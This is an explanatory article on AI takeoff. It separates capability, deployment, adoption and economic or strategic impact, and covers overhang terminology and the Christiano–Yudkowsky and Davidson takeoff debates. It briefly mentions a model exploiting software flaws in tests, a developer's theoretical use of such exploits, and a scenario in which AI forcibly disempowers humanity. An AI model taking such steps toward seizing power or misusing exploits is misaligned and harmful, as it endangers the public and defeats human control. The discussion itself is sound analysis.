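# Capability, deployment, adoption and impact as separate curves in AI takeoff

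## What capability, deployment, adoption and impact each measure

"AI takeoff" means a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) advances far more quickly than before. Writers use the term for a rapid rise in what the best AI systems can do (capability), what developers release (deployment), what people and organisations use (adoption), or how much the economy and the balance of power change (impact). Each has its own curve, and the curves can rise at very different rates.

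The four measures differed widely in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model built by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's staff began to use an early version on 24 February 2026. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. A small number of organisations that maintain important software got access, for cybersecurity work only. According to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later built a second line of models, Claude Fable, to bring similar ability to more people with safeguards in place. Most firms in the United States were not using AI of any kind. The share that did was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according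 to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years.

Capability is what the best existing AI systems can do when competent people use them, whether or not anyone outside the developer has access. The most capable systems at a given date make up the frontier. Deployment means making a system available for use, and includes both use inside the developer (internal deployment) and access for outsiders (release). Adoption means both the decision by a person, team or firm to use a system and the share of them that use it regularly. Diffusion is the social process by which that share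 rises. The economic impact of AI use is the measurable change it causes in output, productivity, prices or employment. The strategic impact of AI is the change it causes in what states, firms or groups can do to one another.

### Capability: hours of human work, or points on an index

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, expresses capability as a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*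 stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long the agent can run alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

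METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, and that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

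A larger limitation is that the test uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and poorly specified goals. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and far worse in some other fields. A METR note (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader but less concrete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Results from models that have taken the same benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities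 Index (ECI)* says the scale has no human baseline. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which developers can train their models to pass.

Both measures reach the public late. METR publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff started working with the model. A published capability curve therefore partly reflects when results were disclosed, and the true frontier may be above it at any date.

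### Deployment: dates and conditions

Deployment has no natural unit, but one can record the date of each release, along with who may use the system, for what purposes, with which safeguards and at what price. Mythos Preview's developer began using the model internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company gave selected partners access, and it then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

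This curve can also fall, which a capability curve rarely does. The successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time although it was no weaker, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations only after the US government had approved it.

Release is a matter of degree. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos. Public users therefore get less capability than the model has, and the gap is largest in the fields where misuse would matter most. Release dates also don't measure use, and internal deployment is on record only when a developer chooses to disclose it.

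A release date also does not show when a usable product becomes available, because a model is seldom a finished product. The legal review site Jotwell, summarising work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a new language model (an invention), a legal research tool built on it (an innovation), and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers (diffusion). In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products based on it are useful. A law firm may have access to a model for a year before anyone sells a tool that its lawyers could use.

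### Adoption: how many use it, and how much

Adoption is usually measured as a percentage, and the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Every two weeks or so, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot. In November it changed the wording to cover any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, reports that 10% of firms said they used AI in September under the old question, and 17.3% in November under the new one. Hardly any of that increase can come from more firms adopting AI, since only two months had passed.

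Weighting firms by employment makes a similar difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a supplement to the same survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. The 32% figure includes all the staff of any firm that uses AI, even if only one department does, so it doesn't measure the share of workers who use AI.

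Adoption rates don't measure how much adopters use AI. Among the adopting firms in that study, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week. The user counts that AI companies publish have the same defect, because they count a person who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who works with an agent all day. For economic questions, hours, tasks or spending would be better measures than the number of users, but few surveys collect them.

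The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to be using AI within six months, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. This is only one correct forecast in a calm period, so it is weak evidence that firms could foresee a sudden change.

### Economic impact: output, productivity, prices and jobs

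Researchers look for economic impact at several levels. They time people on a task with and without AI in experiments, and they survey managers about what has changed. They also look in national accounts for changes in output per hour or in total factor productivity, which is how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output.

Gains at one level may not appear at the next. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI sped up single tasks by 14% to 56%. It also cites a field study in which experienced software developers were slower with AI tools than without, partly because they had to check the results. Speed-ups are also getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) observes that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time a person spends on one task no longer shows what the AI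 contributed.

Surveys of managers detect only effects large enough to notice, so a firm that hires fewer people than it otherwise would may report no effect on employment. National statistics include everything, so a contribution of a few tenths of a percent is obscured by changes in interest rates, trade and energy prices. Total output also doesn't show who gains. Chen's paper uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the amount by which growth in real output exceeds growth in labour income.

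### Why the curves have different shapes

Chen's model of AI and the economy is useful here because it gives each curve an explicit form. Capability grows exponentially, by a constant percentage per year, with no limit. Adoption follows a logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve:

d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d(t) is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated by time t, D is the ceiling (at most 100%), κ is the speed of diffusion and t₀ is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate of d is κ × d × (1 − d/D). In absolute terms, growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to copy, fastest halfway to the ceiling, and slow again near the ceiling because few non-users remain. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/κ years, so with κ at 0.5 it takes almost nine years, however fast capability rises in the meantime.

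In this model, the share of tasks that AI could do also has a ceiling, and the effective rate of automation is that share multiplied by d(t). Chen's middle values assume that 60% of tasks are automatable in the long run and that 80% of those are automated, so the effective rate levels off at 48%. Those values are assumptions for a stress test, and nobody has measured them. With a different ceiling, the rate would still level off, but at a different percentage.

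The exponential form of the capability curve is less secure than the S-curve beside it because it depends on the unit. METR's horizon grows exponentially in hours, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, reports a linear increase on that index over the same years. The two findings are compatible. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon, so 10 points would mean a fourfold horizon and 15 points an eightfold one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions fix the intervals on such an index, much as with IQ. If that is right, and it is hard to see what a natural unit of general ability would be, little can be concluded from a chart that shows capability rising much faster than adoption, because only adoption, as a percentage, has natural units.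 One can still compare the dates when a system first performed a task, when outsiders could use it, and when a quarter of firms did.

### A worked example

A short formula connects three of the curves:

output gain = share of work AI can do × labour's share of output × share adopted × cost saved

The calculation in this example is similar to but simpler than the one the economist Daron Acemoglu uses in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He starts from Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain to the whole economy from cheaper tasks is roughly the weight of those tasks multiplied by the average saving on them. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out a similar four-factor version, but it uses the share of tasks where AI pays for itself, where this example uses the share that firms have adopted.

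Suppose that AI can do 20% of work, that labour receives 60% of output, that firms use AI for 25% of the work it could do, and that it cuts the cost of that work by 30%. The work AI can do then accounts for 12% of output, and the work firms use it for accounts for 3%. Saving 30% on that 3% produces a one-time rise of 0.9% in the level of output. Spread over ten years, this would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

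Now double adoption alone, from 25% to 50%. The gain doubles to 1.8%.

The effect of doubling capability alone is harder to calculate, because capability is not a term in the formula. If capability means METR's time horizon, doubling it will not double the share of work that AI can do. The METR note says that "doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation", because an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes more human labour to repair. Until firms start using AI for the new tasks, the output gain stays at 0.9%. Once they use it for those tasks at the old rate of 25%, the gain rises to 1.1% if the share of work AI can do has grown from 20% to 25%, and to 1.8% if the share has doubled to 40%. Better models could also raise the saving per task, which would raise output sooner, but only where firms already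 use AI and switch to the new model.

Adoption runs into its own limit. At 100% the gain is 3.6%, and after that only wider capability or larger savings can raise it.

In the working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is small partly because the formula covers only existing tasks, which leaves out drugs and services that nobody could make before. The formula also treats research as one more task, although faster research could raise the growth rate itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this its main objection, and contends that wider use of computation in research could by itself double the rate of productivity growth. No measurement supports that conjecture, but the formula cannot represent a lasting change in growth because it calculates a one-time change in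 the level of output.

Bottlenecks make the effect of a large improvement smaller than Hulten's theorem implies, because the theorem is an approximation for small changes. If AI makes one stage of production nearly free while the other stages stay slow, that stage becomes a smaller share of total cost, and further improvements to it are worth less and less. For example, a drug company that designs molecules in an hour still waits years for clinical trials.

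### Strategic impact need not pass through the economy

The formula has no term for power. Strategic impact has no accepted unit, and analysts infer it from tests of dangerous abilities, from incidents, and from judgements about what an actor could do if it chose. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview had almost no weight in adoption surveys and no detectable effect on output. Yet Anthropic, which held the model, had working exploits for software that governments and companies depend on. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used those exploits itself. Under the definition above, that possibility is already a strategic change, even though the company gave the model to defenders instead. The size of that change is hard to judge from outside, because each flaw loses its value to an attacker once the software's maintainers fix it and users install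 the fix.

Output can also rise everywhere without any state gaining much over another, as it would if every country automated its bookkeeping at the same pace.

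## Competing names for the distance between the curves

"Overhang" is the most common name for the distance between two of these curves. Writers on AI use it for at least four situations: computing power exists without the software to use it, a trained model has abilities that nobody has drawn out, a model has known abilities that no product offers, or products offer abilities that few people use. These situations have different remedies and can change at very different speeds, so readers can't check a claim about "the overhang" unless its author says which situation it concerns.

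### Computing power without software

Hardware overhang has the clearest definition. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the term in *Hardware overhang* (2018) for a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for them. If one such system needs 1,000 chips and the world has a million suitable ones, their owners could run a thousand copies almost immediately. If the system needs all million chips, they could run only one. AI Impacts describes this second case as the alternative to an overhang, in which the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, and the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

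Related terms have different meanings. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes that a new algorithm may use existing computers so much more efficiently that a general AI needs only a small fraction of them. Others use "compute overhang" to refer to the training of models. *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests defining it as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Doing so would produce a better model, whereas a hardware overhang produces many copies of one model. The post advises people to define the term or avoid it, warning that they will otherwise be widely misunderstood.

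Some people who worried about AI once used hardware overhang to argue for speed. They held that developers should advance quickly so that the best systems would always occupy most of the world's hardware, and no breakthrough could suddenly fill idle machines with thousands of copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls this "suicidal", arguing that nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

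Much of the idle hardware is now in use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily have switched to making AI chips. AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but demand has grown faster, and rents for four-year-old chips, which had been falling, have begun to rise sharply. Today's systems face a shortage of computing capacity, though a far more efficient algorithm could bring back the hardware overhang.

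### Ability inside a trained model

Developers find out what a language model can do largely by trying it, so they may miss some of its abilities. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) applied the phrase "capability overhang" to OpenAI's new model GPT-4 in the 21 March issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 321*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do, and so nobody knew the full extent of plausible misuse either. The phrase had appeared in the press with the same meaning by December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. It is unclear who coined it.

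Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's hidden abilities, for example with a better prompt, further training, or software that lets the model use tools. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the "elicitation overhang" has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning, which brings out much of a model's ability by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. More ability may remain hidden in messy work whose results are hard to check. To set an upper limit on how much, the commenter suggests assuming that better elicitation would make models as good at messy work as they are at the kinds of task developers have trained them on. The commenter is relying on personal judgement rather than measurement.

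Tests record only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, so undiscovered abilities make the measured capability curve too low by an unknown amount. Strictly speaking, this is an error in one curve rather than a distance between two of the four.

### Ability without a product, and products without users

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, uses the term "product overhang" in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a podcast from February 2026. He recalls that when he began work on the tool, the model seemed ready to write code, but nobody had built a product that used this ability. This is a distance between capability and deployment that a small team could close.

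Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in *Looking Ahead to 2026*. His "model overhang" is a state in which capability outpaces "our current ability to use it to have real world impact", which extends the term to the impact curve. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* explains his phrase as abilities that people will unlock later through new prompting techniques, further training or finding the right use. This explanation combines two problems. Researchers have to discover new techniques, while customers who neglect a known use need training, persuasion or a lower price.

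"Deployment overhang" has no datable first use. The You On AI Encyclopedia's undated entry *Deployment Overhang* defines it as the gap between what frontier systems can do and what users and institutions have learned to do with them. The same sentence also calls it "a lag period", so the term covers both the size of the gap and how long it lasts.

*The Capability Overhang* (2026), a Global Governance Institute commentary by David Timis, also treats the overhang as a period, one in which models can carry out complex tasks but businesses, schools and regulators lack the safeguards and plans to make use of them. Faster adoption would reduce an overhang that was only unused value, but if the overhang is partly a lack of safeguards, faster adoption without new ones could make matters worse.

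### OpenAI's definitions of January 2026

OpenAI gave "capability overhang" two meanings within three days. On 18 January, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described it as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. On 21 January, George Osborne, who runs the company's programme for governments, used the term in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) for the gap "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else".

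These two gaps can change independently. If every user got twice as much value from AI, the gap between ability and value would narrow, but heavy users would still be ahead of light users by the same ratio. If the heaviest users cut back to everyone else's level, the gap between users would disappear, but more of AI's ability would go unused.

The report that accompanied Osborne's article, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), defines the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Its main figure, however, compares users with one another. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates as it works through a problem before answering. It included only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs 20 US dollars a month, so that everyone had the same access. The "power user", at the 95th percentile, used seven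 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Power users used almost three times as many per message, which suggests that they also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, even without counting their use of the company's programming tool.

A footnote in the report calls the comparison an "imperfect proxy" because it does not measure the most the tools can do. This is a serious weakness in a measure of overhang. The ratio doesn't include capability, so a new model that was twice as capable would leave it at seven until users changed their habits. Reasoning tokens also measure how much computation the model does, regardless of whether the result is useful, so someone who gives ChatGPT hard problems all day and gets nothing useful back still counts as a power user.

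OpenAI considers its estimate conservative because it covers only Plus subscribers and leaves out people on more expensive plans. But in poorer countries, the few people who can afford 20 dollars a month may use AI more intensively than the average resident. That complicates the report's comparison of more than 70 countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning in that comparison, and the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per subscriber as the lagging ones.

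Osborne writes that such differences "already translate into real productivity gains". The evidence in OpenAI's report is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which those who used more of the advanced features said they saved more time. People whose work suits AI would probably both use more features and save more time, so the correlation does not show whether other workers would save more time by using more features.

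Other figures in the report come closer to measuring how much of a product's ability people leave unused. Among paying business users active in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Some may not have needed these features.

OpenAI sells the product it describes as underused, and its report offers governments the company's own programmes in education, health, training and cybersecurity as the remedy. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treats the claim that users are the bottleneck as a story that OpenAI and Microsoft were both telling at the time. Both companies have an interest in calling any difference between users a shortfall, though that does not make the usage figures wrong.

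### Gap and lag

A gap is the difference in level between two curves at one date, or the vertical distance between them on a chart. A lag is how much later one curve reaches a given level than the other, or the horizontal distance.

Calculating a gap requires both curves to be in the same unit, so one cannot subtract a percentage of firms from a number of hours. One could, however, compare the longest task that the best systems can complete with the longest task that a typical firm hands over to AI, measuring both in hours of human work.

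Suppose that the typical firm always does with AI what the best systems could do twelve months earlier. The lag is then a constant 12 months. If the length of task that the best systems can complete doubles at a steady rate, the gap, as a ratio, is:

gap = 2^(lag / doubling time)

OpenAI's report puts the doubling time at about seven months. At that rate, the length of the tasks the best systems can do doubles about 1.7 times (12/7) during a twelve-month lag, so these systems can do tasks about 3.3 times as long as those the typical firm gives them. With a doubling time of four months, task length doubles three times and the gap is 8 times, although firms still trail by twelve months.

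The gap can grow even while firms speed up. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, and firms cut their lag from twelve months to eight. The gap rises from 3.3 times to 4 times. To keep it at 3.3 times, firms would have to cut their lag to just under seven months.

The choice of scale has a similar effect. Suppose the best systems can complete ten-hour tasks and the typical firm hands over three-hour ones, a difference of seven hours. Seven months later, at the slower rate of progress, both figures have doubled, to twenty hours and six, and the difference is fourteen hours. On a chart with a linear scale, the curves have moved apart, although the ratio and the lag are unchanged. On an index that rises in a straight line, as Epoch AI's roughly did, a constant lag would appear as a constant number of points.

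A widening gap therefore does not show that adoption has slowed. Showing that requires measuring the lag on at least two dates. OpenAI says in its report that the overhang "is growing as innovation outpaces adoption", but it compares heavy and typical users at only one point in time, which cannot show how the gap or the lag has changed.

A lag can't be fully measured until it ends. If a capability appeared eighteen months ago and the typical firm still does not use it, the lag is at least eighteen months and may turn out to be ten years. An average over completed cases leaves out the slow ones, so it makes adoption of recent systems look faster than it is.

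### Where each lag begins and ends

"Diffusion lag" is the broadest of the names. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their claim that in some fields "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation". Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that organisations make consequential predictions about people mostly with simple statistical models that are decades old, and not with the methods behind today's language models. In this sense, a diffusion lag is the time between a technique becoming ready for practical use and becoming ordinary practice in a field.

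That definition doesn't cover the time a developer keeps a system to itself or the time between use and results. Three narrower lags, with the working names "release lag", "adoption lag" and "effect lag", separate these stages. The term "diffusion lag" follows Narayanan and Kapoor's wording. Other writers may use the same terms but measure from different events.

| Lag | Start | End | Threshold to state |
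|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion lag | A technique is ready for practical use | It is ordinary practice in a field | What counts as ordinary practice |
| Release lag | A system inside the developer first has the capability | Outsiders can use it | How reliable the system must be, and which outsiders count |
| Adoption lag | Possible users can get the system | A stated share of them use it regularly | For example, a quarter of firms, every week |
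| Effect lag | That share use it regularly | An economic or strategic effect is measurable | For example, output per hour 1% higher than at similar firms without AI |

A measured lag can depend as much on the thresholds chosen as on the events. Mythos Preview's release lag was six weeks for Anthropic's selected partners, but it has no end date for the general public.

When adoption follows an S-curve, two analysts studying the same technology could report lags that differ by a factor of two because they chose different thresholds. In Chen's logistic formula, with the speed of diffusion κ at 0.5 per year, adoption takes about 2.2 years to rise from 10% to 25% of its ceiling and about 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 50%.

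Effect lags also depend on how precisely the effect is measured, since a more precise survey finds it sooner. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Timis, in the Global Governance Institute commentary, writes that organisations took fifteen years to catch up with the technology, but he doesn't say when the fifteen years began. They are mostly an effect lag if they began with Solow's remark, when computers were already common, but they also include adoption if they began when the first office computers arrived. His figure therefore can't serve as a forecast for AI.

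The release, adoption and effect lags do not always occur in order. A developer's staff adopt a system before its release, and Mythos Preview had a strategic impact with almost no adoption. The lags add up to a total only when each stage starts after the previous one, as when a hospital buys a released product, trains its doctors to use it, and later sees shorter waiting times.

### When stored ability comes out suddenly

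"Overhang" suggests that something has built up and could be released all at once, whereas "gap" and "lag" imply nothing about what will happen next. Even a very large stock of unused capability produces no jump if people draw on it slowly. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the size of an overhang and the rate at which developers use it up as separate quantities.

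A jump is likely when only one input is missing and that input can spread quickly and cheaply. Second Thoughts explains the rapid spread of the World Wide Web this way. By the early 1990s, homes and offices had computers (many with modems), telephone cables reached nearly everywhere, and people wanted the services the Web could offer. Software for idle chips would fit the same pattern, because copying a program costs almost nothing. So would a new prompting technique, which works on every copy of a model the day someone publishes it. A developer could also cause a jump by lifting restrictions. Anthropic, for example, could give the public the full ability of the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 in a day by removing its safeguards.

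Most of the distance between capability and adoption in ordinary firms looks different, even if the unused ability is as real as tests suggest, which some researchers dispute. Before a hospital can use AI to draft discharge letters, it has to connect the system to its patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes, train its staff and decide who checks the drafts. Another hospital may have settled liability but still be unable to connect the system to its records.

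Suppose, for example, that a firm needs five things before it can use AI well, and has an independent 50% chance of having each one. About 3% of firms then have all five, and supplying one of them to every firm raises the share to about 6%. But if every firm lacks only that one, supplying it raises the share from zero to 100%. Real firms fall somewhere in between, since a well-run firm tends to have several of the five at once. A single breakthrough would therefore release some of the stored ability quickly, mostly at firms that were nearly ready, and the rest would follow as firms made the slower adjustments.

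Computing power can now be in short supply too. In its text of 18 January, OpenAI equates seven times the thinking power with seven times the computing power. Second Thoughts estimates that installed AI capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, adding enough chips for a sevenfold rise in total use would take about 20 months, or somewhat less if models came to need less computing power in the meantime.

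## How definitions of takeoff mix the curves

People who call AI takeoff "slow" or "fast" often don't say which curve they mean. Some of the best-known definitions measure how quickly AI systems improve, while others measure how quickly the world economy changes. The same course of events can therefore be fast by one definition and slow by another.

### Bostrom, Hanson and Christiano

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured takeoff as the time from the first AI at roughly human level to one that far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. AI Impacts lists his three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These classes measure capability, so a takeoff would be the same length even if the developer then kept the superintelligence in a sealed laboratory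 for fifty years. Yet AI Impacts introduces them as answers to the question of how quickly AI goes from being a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, which concerns impact.

The economist Robin Hanson looks at the whole economy. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a compilation of competing meanings, he treats AI as an input to production, like electricity, rather than an invention that arrives on a particular day. He expects many projects to advance together, with none outstripping the rest of the world. The compilation lists this as a "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, because Hanson has also argued that AI could make output double within months.

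In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that also uses world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a drastic change. The compilation adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

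### The premise about adoption in Christiano's argument

Christiano uses this measure of impact to argue about capability. His essay starts from the idea that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He argues that this earlier AI would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to overwhelm humanity suddenly, debated the essay with him in a written chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

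Profit gives developers a reason to build less powerful AI first. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and enjoyed six months of "absurd profits". The economic effects should therefore appear early. Christiano thought that AI able to push growth to, say, 50% a year would probably come years before AI able to push it to 100%.

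Part of the debate was about capability alone. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concluded from this that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution did not select for usefulness but AI developers will, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. The disagreement is hard to settle because human evolution is a single case.

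Even if usefulness rises smoothly, the argument works only if people adopt the weaker systems so widely and so soon that world output responds before the stronger systems take effect. Christiano appeals to continuity again to defend this premise, arguing that AI is slow to deploy now, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and AI in between will take an intermediate time.

Yudkowsky rejected the premise because he thought most of the delay comes from regulation and bureaucracy, which a moderately better AI can't remove. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would not get people vaccinated sooner. He also argued that flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place.

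These examples do not show that every use of AI will be slow, and Yudkowsky conceded that a company might make a lot of money from a superhuman translator. But making large profits is much easier than doubling world output. World output is somewhat above 100 trillion dollars a year, so a developer could earn a trillion dollars a year and still account for less than 1% of it. The argument from profit gives good reason to think that companies will sell the weaker systems, but much less reason to think that the whole economy will reorganise around them in time.

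By Christiano's test, the same two AI systems, invented on the same dates, can produce a slow or a fast takeoff depending on how quickly each is adopted. Suppose a weaker AI appears in year 0 and could double world output in four years once it is in wide use. A stronger AI appears in year 6 and could double output in one year. If each takes three years to come into wide use, the four-year doubling runs from year 3 to year 7 and the one-year doubling starts in year 9, so takeoff is slow. Now suppose the weaker AI takes eight years, because banks and ministries have to rebuild their procedures around it, while the stronger AI takes only six months because it can do the rebuilding itself. The one-year doubling then runs from the middle of year 6 to the middle of year 7, before the weaker AI has had much effect, so takeoff is fast.

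Passing the test does not guarantee a warning either, because in the slow case the stronger AI exists in year 6, a year before the four-year doubling finishes.

Christiano accepted in the chat that his forecast depends on whether people use AI. He thought a hard (sudden) takeoff was very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, people refused or were unable to use it to speed up AI progress, and then one day became willing.

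### Davidson's two takeoffs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, separated the capability and impact curves in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He uses "capabilities takeoff" for how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, and "impact takeoff" for how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. For the economy, he counts an extra $5 trillion of world output a year as significant, and roughly a tenfold rise in the growth rate as transformative.

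His main measure of capability takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything a person could do remotely and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. If 2% of all pay was for time spent writing emails, automating emails would add two percentage points. Open Philanthropy uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that could readily perform about 100% of these tasks.

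AI can "automate" a task only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If an AI writes excellent emails but the world can run only one copy of it, it can perform the task but can't automate it. The measure therefore combines the quality of the best systems with the number of copies people can run.

Davidson measures impact takeoff with world output, in two ways. The first is the time it takes for annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate of 3%, and 20% because he expects people to struggle to keep up with change at that speed. The second is the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In his table of world output since 5000 BC, the largest ratio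 is 2.7, in the nineteenth century, although he notes that a ratio above 4 may have occurred around the agricultural revolution.

Davidson writes that capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. Regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks could keep advanced AI out of the economy, and if people removed these obstacles over many decades, a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. Impact takeoff could instead be the faster of the two, because the delay before broad adoption might shrink as AI becomes more advanced. Suppose AI reaches one level of ability in year 0 and a higher level in year 5, and the lag between ability and impact is six years for the first level but two for the second. The impacts then arrive in years 6 and 7, only one year apart. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps an AI out of the economy until it forcibly disempowers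 humanity.

Physical inputs can also limit output. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay fixed, because cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff but harder to forecast, and he trusts his capability figures more.

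Davidson's output figures need particular care because his model "assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI", a limitation listed in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* In the median results, five years before full automation becomes possible, world output doubles every 8.4 years. One year before, it doubles every 0.7 years. These figures are for an economy that uses each new ability at once. With realistic lags, output would accelerate later, and by an amount that can't be estimated from the model.

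Readers have confused measures of capability with measures of economic output. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence describes economic output as the central measure in Davidson's report, although Davidson writes that he mainly emphasises capability.

### How "readily" brings adoption into a capability measure

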